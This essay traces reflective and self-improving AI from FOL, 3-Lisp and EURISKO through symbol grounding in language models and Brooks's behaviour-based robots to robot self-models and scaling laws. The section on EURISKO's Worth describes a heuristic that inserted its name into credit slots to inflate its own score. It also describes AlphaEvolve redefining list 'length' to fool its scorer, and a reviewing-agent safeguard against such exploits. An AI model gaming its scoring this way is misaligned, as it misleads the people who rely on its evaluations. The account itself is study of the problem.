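FOL could apply the same method to itself. A theory called META had symbols for formulas and proofs, which Weyhrauch attached to the data structures that FOL used for them. If FOL proved in META that a formula was provable, it could accept the formula without constructing the proof.

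FOL did not check the attached code, so a bug in the addition routine would have led it to accept false sums. FOL also had no way to attach a symbol to anything outside the computer. A medical program could have attached its symbol for a patient to the patient's record, but not to the patient.

3-Lisp, the language in Smith's 1982 dissertation, gave a running program this kind of access to itself. Smith first objected that ordinary LISP blurs the difference between a thing and its name. Evaluating (+ 2 3) returns the numeral 5, which is another name for the number five, but evaluating an expression that refers to the first element of the list (A B) returns the element itself. People seldom notice this, but a program that reasons about its own expressions can make mistakes if it confuses a rule with the rule's name, so 3-Lisp kept things and their names strictly apart.

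A program in 3-Lisp could also call a reflective procedure, which received the expression the program was about to process, the current values of its variables, and a description of everything it still had to do. The procedure ran as if it were part of the interpreter. It could change a variable and hand control back to the program, which would continue with the new value. If it did not hand control back, the program stopped. Another reflective procedure could interrupt the first one in the same way, so in principle there was an infinite tower of interpreters. Smith showed that the computer had to run only a finite number of them at any time.

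Here the program's description of itself is the code that runs it, an arrangement Maes called procedural reflection. Changing the description changes the program, so the causal connection that Maes illustrated with a robot arm takes almost no extra work to achieve. A declarative description, such as a statement that a calculation must finish within a minute, can be much simpler, but something else then has to make the program satisfy it.

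A symbolic program's best-grounded symbols are therefore probably those for its own code. EURISKO's work on LISP supports this. After it conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, one of its heuristics suggested trying the EQ test first whenever the program called EQUAL. Lenat was surprised that this made EQUAL faster. The cause was a small bug in that version of LISP, which its maintainers then fixed. So EURISKO had found a fact about the system it was running on that the people around it had not known.

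EURISKO's mistakes in this domain had equally real effects. After working out which objects were atoms, LISP's basic symbols, it could wreck its own environment by overwriting their data, which no mistake about spaceships could have done.

### What did EURISKO's Worth measure?

EURISKO stored the usefulness of a thing separately from the usefulness of its record of that thing. Its record for energy guns had a Worth of 100, which rated the guns as equipment for ships, and a MyWorth of 400, which rated the record itself. MyWorth started at 500 and fell after EURISKO spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little.

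The guns' Worth depended on simulated battles, so it could be wrong and EURISKO could correct it. But the battles tested designs only against the Traveller rules. Under those rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. "Crew" worked well as a symbol for a number in the rules, but it had little connection to real sailors. Lenat acknowledged that the program had mostly discovered loopholes in the rules rather than principles of naval design.

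The worth of a heuristic was easier to corrupt, as the self-crediting heuristic showed. The earliest published account of it appears to be in Lenat's 1983 paper, which calls it H59. In Lenat's version, the heuristic added its name to promising conjectures as they appeared, which he described as finessing the evaluation mechanism. In Johnson's version, published in August 1984, it looked through the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. Johnson wrote that the heuristic "in effect, had learned how to cheat", but in both versions it needed only to make an edit that happened to raise its own score, without any idea of cheating.

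In a log that Lenat (1981) saved from a run on March 20 of that year, a task to find examples of perfect squares carries the tag "CreditTo H7". The program stored this credit as text in a list, and any heuristic that could edit the list could have replaced H7 with another name.

Lenat does not give the formula for updating a heuristic's worth, but a simple one shows the effect. Suppose each credit moves the heuristic's worth a tenth of the way toward the worth of the discovery. If a heuristic starts at 500 and signs its name to *n* discoveries worth 950 each, its own worth becomes

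950 − 450 × 0.9^*n*

which is about 895 after 20 discoveries, even if it contributed to none of them.

It may now be possible to check the episode. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the programs in 2023 among Lenat's old Stanford files, which had been inaccessible until his death. Another enthusiast has since run EURISKO with almost no changes.

Maes required a causal connection in both directions, but Worth had a reliable one in only one. Changing a heuristic's Worth affected what EURISKO did next, but the number could rise without any change in the heuristic's usefulness. Running time was different because the computer's clock measured it. Lenat's protected code prevented one way of corrupting Worth but did not give the program a better measure of usefulness.

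*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes EURISKO's parasitic heuristics as capturing the criterion used to score them. Newer systems do this too. A user of AlphaEvolve, quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it. The scoring code presumably requested the list's length and used whatever number was returned.

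In an evolutionary search, a single program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard in a system called Vesper. After a program passes its tests, a separate AI agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Any program it judges to be exploiting the scoring cannot become a parent. This moves part of the judgment outside the program, but the agent still has to check the code against what people wanted when they set the task.

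### Smith's reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum

After EURISKO, Lenat moved on to Cyc, whose symbols stood for almost everything except its own code. Smith had made self-description work in 3-Lisp, but he did not expect Cyc to succeed in describing the world. His *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991) is a long reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum's case for the project. Smith complained that they went straight from sweeping hypotheses about knowledge to detailed plans for building a knowledge base, without explaining what it takes for an entry to mean something.

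Smith himself thought that meaning depends on how a system uses its representations and on the system's circumstances. The entries in Cyc got their meaning from the people who wrote and read them. To have meanings of its own, a system would have to sense the world it represented, act on it and depend on the results.

A list of facts, such as a train timetable, leaves out some of what a person needs to act on it. The timetable can state that a train leaves at 9:00, but to catch it, a traveler also has to know that it is now 8:50 and that this is the right station. The traveler can't learn this from more general facts about trains, but can get the time from a clock, because the clock keeps pace with it. Rodney Brooks wanted to connect robots to their surroundings in a similarly direct way, through sensors and motors.

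Lenat and Feigenbaum regarded AI as an experimental science and thought the best way to settle such questions was to build the program and see. Building Cyc did not settle whether Smith was right. Its successful uses don't refute him, because they relied on people to connect its answers with real patients and records, and its shortcomings may have had other causes.

Language models are harder to explain on Smith's position. They acquired much of the common sense that Cyc lacked, and the earlier ones did so from text alone. So a system apparently does not need direct engagement with the world to give sensible answers about it. Smith could reply that the text came from people who were engaged with the world, and that a model can give sensible answers without the words meaning anything to it.

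### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

A model that learns only from text is in much the same position as Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary, though it has far more text to learn from. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) holds that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a well-known case for this in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and eventually answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. As a prediction about performance, the story has held up poorly,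 since current models give practical advice on a wide range of unfamiliar problems, though they have read far more than the octopus had. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on performance, however, and Harnad argued in 2024 that ChatGPT was still ungrounded.

Mollo and Millière disagree. They separate five things people have meant by grounding, including links to the senses and links between words, and argue that the original problem was about reference, or what connects a representation to a particular thing in the world. In their view, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and learning or selection has favored it for doing so. A dog's reaction to the smell of a rabbit would qualify, unlike a cloud shaped like a rabbit.

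They think some language models meet this standard, particularly those trained on people's ratings of their answers. If raters reward a model for correctly stating that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the reward depends partly on a fact about Australia, so the training favors internal states that track such facts. On this account, a model can meet the standard without a camera, and adding one would not be enough to meet it.

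Some evidence suggests that models carry the required information. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple calculation could recover a place's approximate latitude and longitude from the numbers Llama 2 models produce internally when they process its name. This does not establish the other half of the standard, that training favored those numbers because they track real locations and not just because they helped predict text.

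One objection is that the connection to Australia still passes through the raters. In a 2025 paper, Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argued that language models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it, because they work with content that people have already grounded. They seem right about where the connection comes from, but people also depend on others for the meaning of many words. Most people who talk about quarks, for example, have never done an experiment that could detect one.

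Tests of what models can write are unlikely to settle the dispute. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents a test that required models to construct a meaning for an unknown word, "kluben". A good answer shows that a model can use a new word sensibly, but Searle would say his rulebook could produce the same answer.

For self-improvement, it matters more that models can now act on computers. When a model edits a program and the program crashes, the crash does not depend on anyone's interpretation. In this respect, the model's symbols for the code are about as well connected to what they stand for as EURISKO's were.

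A language model's descriptions of its own internal workings are not reliably connected to those workings. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers did not match the method it used. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for a causal connection by inserting the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time.

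## Does a machine need explicit models of the world and of itself?

If a system's descriptions are unreliable, it may do better without them. From the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that robots mostly did not need descriptions of the world and should connect sensing directly to action. If the same is true of a program's description of itself, the builders of reflective programs misdirected their effort.

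Brooks was reacting to robots like Shakey, which the California research institute SRI developed from 1966 to 1972. Shakey moved around specially prepared rooms with large painted blocks and wedges. A person typed in a goal, such as pushing a block to another room. A computer analyzed the picture from Shakey's camera and added what it found to a formal-logic description of the rooms. The STRIPS planner used this description to work out a series of actions, which Shakey carried out.

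*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) calls this division into sensing, planning and execution the dominant view when Brooks began. Its drawback is that the planner works only from the description, which goes out of date whenever something moves. If a robot needs a minute to update its description and make a plan, a person can walk about 80 meters before the robot acts.

### How one layer overrides another

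Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work by task instead. Each layer of the control system connected sensors to motors and produced some complete behavior. He built and debugged the bottom layer first, then added others without changing it. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers:

| Layer | What it does | How it affects the layer below |
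|---|---|---|
| 0 | Moves away from nearby objects and stops if something is directly ahead | |
| 1 | Wanders in a new random direction about every ten seconds | Replaces the command to move away |
| 2 | Looks for distant open space and heads for it | Replaces the random direction |

The layers consist of small modules that run at the same time and send one another messages along wires. They share no memory, and no module is in overall control. A wire from a higher layer can inhibit a lower module, blocking its output for a short time, or suppress a module's usual input, replacing it with another message.

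In Allen's bottom layer, one module treated every object the sonar detected as pushing the robot away with a force that fell with the square of the distance. It added these forces, and if the total was large enough, a module called Runaway sent the motors a command to move the robot in the direction of the total force.

The next layer had a module called Avoid, which added the same force to the direction the robot was supposed to wander in. Suppose the wandering direction is north, with a strength of 1, and an object 1 meter away pushes with a force of 1. A box 2 meters to the east then pushes west with a force of 1/4, so Avoid's combined direction is about 14 degrees west of north. If the box were 1 meter away, the direction would be 45 degrees west of north. Avoid's command suppressed Runaway's, which would have sent the robot due west. If Avoid stopped sending commands, Runaway's got through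 again. The module that stopped the robot in front of obstacles worked throughout.

The robot Allen spent several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. Two people could herd it through a doorway. Sometimes a sonar error gave Allen a goal on the far side of a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then nearly canceled out, and the robot stopped. Another module detected that the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started a search for a new goal. Allen could therefore recover without any record of what had gone wrong.

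### The world as its own model

In 1986 Brooks still considered maps crucial, and he planned higher layers that would build them and reason about objects. But in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he reported that once a robot was properly connected to the world, the need for traditional symbolic representations "soon fades entirely". He argued that the world was its own best model because it was always up to date and contained every detail. A robot only had to sense it in the right way and often enough. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) argued that explicit models got in the way of simple forms of intelligence.

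Brooks also appealed to evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move, sense and survive. However, the time evolution took is only a rough guide to difficulty. Brooks mentioned a rival explanation, that symbols were the key invention and progress was fast once they existed, but he rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his.

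The most ambitious of these robots, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behavior modules did not communicate with one another. After one module found a can and lined the robot up with it, the arm's modules, which monitored the wheels, began to move the arm because the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers, so a person could also give Herbert a can directly.

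Another robot, Toto, showed that the approach did not rule out maps. When Toto came to a new landmark, such as a corridor, one of a set of identical behaviors assigned itself to that landmark and formed links to the behaviors for neighboring landmarks. To reach a destination, the robot spread a signal from the goal along these links. The linked behaviors were a model of the building, but not a central description that other modules could consult.

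### Coke cans and coffee cups

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, replied that behavior of this kind works only when the situation contains enough clues about what to do next. A jigsaw puzzle does, because a player can check whether a piece fits just by looking at it and the gap, and a correct move never makes a later one impossible. Making tea for guests, however, requires anticipating how many cups are needed and whether the loaded tray will stay balanced on the way to the parlor.

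Kirsh pointed out that the signals inside Brooks's robots varied with things in the world, which makes them representations on some definitions. He therefore framed the dispute in terms of concepts instead of representations. A creature with a concept can recognize a property that several things share and consider whether something else might have it too.

Two of his arguments bear on self-improvement, and the first is about learning. If a robot picks up Coke cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny round surface, that skill won't transfer to a coffee cup. To apply what it has learned, the robot needs to represent what the two objects have in common.

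The second is about recovering from failure. The same failure can have several causes, each needing a different repair. A radio repairer whose usual adjustments don't work reasons about how the radio produces sound, whereas a robot whose only response is to try a simpler behavior soon runs out of options. Searching again for a goal worked well for Allen when the old goal was behind a wall, but it would not have helped with a broken wheel.

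Brooks thought it unfair to dismiss an approach because it could not yet do some particular thing. Nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, he argued, and an elephant is worth studying even though it doesn't play chess. His robots had shown simple behavior in complicated worlds, and he conceded that he was only hoping the same methods would extend to sophisticated reasoning. Traditional AI had shown such reasoning in very simple worlds, but had not shown that its methods would extend to complicated ones.

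### Maps came back

The approach was a commercial success. In 1990 Brooks and two colleagues from MIT founded iRobot, which in 2002 introduced the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that covered a floor with simple reactive behaviors and no map. It was cheap and worked in ordinary homes, which Shakey could not have done. But a robot without a map cannot determine which parts of the floor it has missed, and in 2015 iRobot released a Roomba that built a map.

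Researchers also brought planning back. In the three-layer architectures that Gat describes, a fast layer connects sensors to motors, a slow one makes plans, and a middle one chooses which behaviors to run and keeps track of what has happened. The fast layer uses Brooks's methods, which suggests that he was right about how a robot should handle tasks like avoiding a chair, though Kirsh was right that those methods have limits.

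### Robots in 2026

Many humanoid robots now have a similar division, but between learned models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), one model plans the task and a second, called a vision-language-action model, turns the plan into movements. On November 10, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which has the same name as the paper.

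DeepMind tested both types together on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots took metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time, although the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. If the figure applies to individual brackets and the errors are independent, a robot would place ten in a row correctly about 66 percent of the time.

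Progress in the laboratory was fast but uneven. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), another Chinese report, compares the new model with an earlier one. The success rate rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox lid and from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug. The rate for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan reached only 52 percent, up from 0.

General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent, and they are improving quickly. In Anthropic's tests, they mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that already handled movement. They could not control humanoid robots without such a controller.

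Robots learned these skills from human demonstrations, not from rules written by programmers. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who devised a set of household challenges explains that a person remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. He had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do both from vision alone.

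These results support Brooks in one respect, since robots became useful in ordinary surroundings without anyone writing a logical description of those surroundings. They do not support his stronger claim that representations are mostly unnecessary, because a large learned model has plenty of internal structure that could represent objects and places, even if nobody designed it. Such a model can also handle hundreds of different objects, which is roughly the transfer from cans to cups that Kirsh thought would require representations. These robots still plan, though largely without a hand-written model of the world, and a planning model that passes on instructions in words is using explicit symbols.

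### Improvement by trial

Brooks's robots improved mainly because people added layers to them. In 1990 he listed two unsolved problems that a self-improving robot would have to overcome: how to automate the construction or modification of individual behaviors, and how to automate the connections between them. *A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes how Genghis, one of his walking robots, became more capable as he enlarged its control network in stages, and suggests that such demonstrations might help researchers learn to build much larger networks automatically.

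Genghis did learn part of its walking. In 1990 Brooks and Pattie Maes, who had earlier written about reflective programs, gave it a set of ready-made leg movements and had it learn when to use them. Sensors under the body gave negative feedback when it touched the ground, and a small wheel that trailed behind gave positive feedback when the robot moved forward. Each behavior kept its own statistics and calculated:

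*relevance* = *correlation with positive feedback* − *correlation with negative feedback*

It then looked for conditions that made good feedback more likely, such as whether another leg was raised. Within minutes Genghis was walking with three legs on the ground and three in the air, a pattern many insects use. The robot had no model of its body, and no module worked out the pattern for all six legs.

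But people had written the robot's movements and chosen its feedback, and the robot learned only when to use each movement. The method also did not transfer easily. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor tried it on a simulated robot, which could not learn to walk without sometimes falling over. A six-legged robot can raise three legs and still stand securely on the others, but a four-legged one can safely raise only one at a time and must keep its weight over the remaining three, so random attempts are more likely to end in a fall.

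Trial and error also takes time. If a robot needs 10 seconds to test a way of walking, testing 10,000 ways takes about 28 hours and may wear out its motors. A simulation that runs 1,000 times faster would take less than two minutes, but somebody or something has to supply an accurate model of the robot.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell built a four-legged robot that made such a model for itself. They told it what its parts were, but not how they fitted together. The robot had eight motors and could measure how far its body tilted. It repeated three steps:

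1. It performed an action and recorded the resulting tilt.
2. It searched for arrangements of its parts that would explain all the measurements so far, using a physics simulator.
3. It chose the next action to be one about which the best candidate models disagreed.

Suppose three candidate models all predict a tilt of 10 degrees for one action, but predict tilts of 5, 12 and 20 degrees for another. Only the second action would distinguish between them, and its result should rule out at least one. After 16 actions, the robot used its best model to develop a way of walking in simulation, then tried it in reality.

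The researchers then removed part of a leg. The robot's model no longer predicted its sensor readings, so it repeated the same steps, arrived at a model with a shorter leg and used that to find a new way of walking. Kirsh thought this kind of recovery would be hard without a model. Unlike Allen, the robot could use a failure to infer its cause.

But a robot does not always need to find the cause. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot about 13,000 ways of walking, computed beforehand with a simulation of the intact robot. After damage, the robot tried one that had done well in the simulation. If that worked badly, it lowered its performance estimates for similar ones and tried something different. It usually found a good way to walk in under two minutes, without working out which leg was broken. It still relied on a model of itself, but the model could be out of date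 as long as it gave the robot good ways of walking to try.

Later self-models needed less help from people. In 2019 Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson had a robot arm make 1,000 random movements and trained a neural network to predict where the arm's hand would end up, without giving the network a list of parts. After about 35 hours of training, its predictions were accurate to within roughly 4 centimeters. The arm picked up and moved objects successfully every time when it could check its position as it went, but only 44 percent of the time when it relied on the model alone. When the researchers replaced one part of the arm with a deformed one, the robot could detect the change and retrain its model.

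The first of these results supports both sides. The model allowed the arm to plan movements it had never practiced, and frequent sensing corrected the model's mistakes, as Brooks would have expected. The network's self-description was also useful without being explicit, since it consisted of numbers that a person could not read as a description of an arm.

### When is running the program enough?

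These robots modeled their bodies but not their own learning procedures. The Cornell robot could discover that one of its legs had become shorter, but it could not use its body model to improve how it searched for models. For a self-improving program, a model of the learning procedure matters more than a model of the body.

Oren Etzioni, who had analyzed why PRODIGY's learning worked, argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers could study complete agents just as well in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases. Brooks's advice suits such environments especially well, because a program can run its own code instead of consulting a model of it. EURISKO discovered its shortcut for EQUAL this way. When tests are easy to run and mistakes are easy to undo, a program may therefore need only a very limited model of itself.

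Training a large language model is neither quick nor cheap, so a developer cannot try thousands of full-sized versions. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final prediction error from much smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted their results to a formula:

*error* = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is the amount of computation, *b* is a negative number, and *c* is the error that would remain however much computation the developers used. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation cuts the part of the error above *c* by 10 percent. A 10,000-fold increase is four such steps, so about 66 percent of that part would remain.

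This formula is an explicit model of how a learned system improves, and a person can read and check it. People chose its form and decided which runs to use, but a program could do the same calculations to compare designs for its successor. However, the formula covers only the average error. OpenAI found that some abilities were hard to predict from smaller models. For example, performance on one task had got worse as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.
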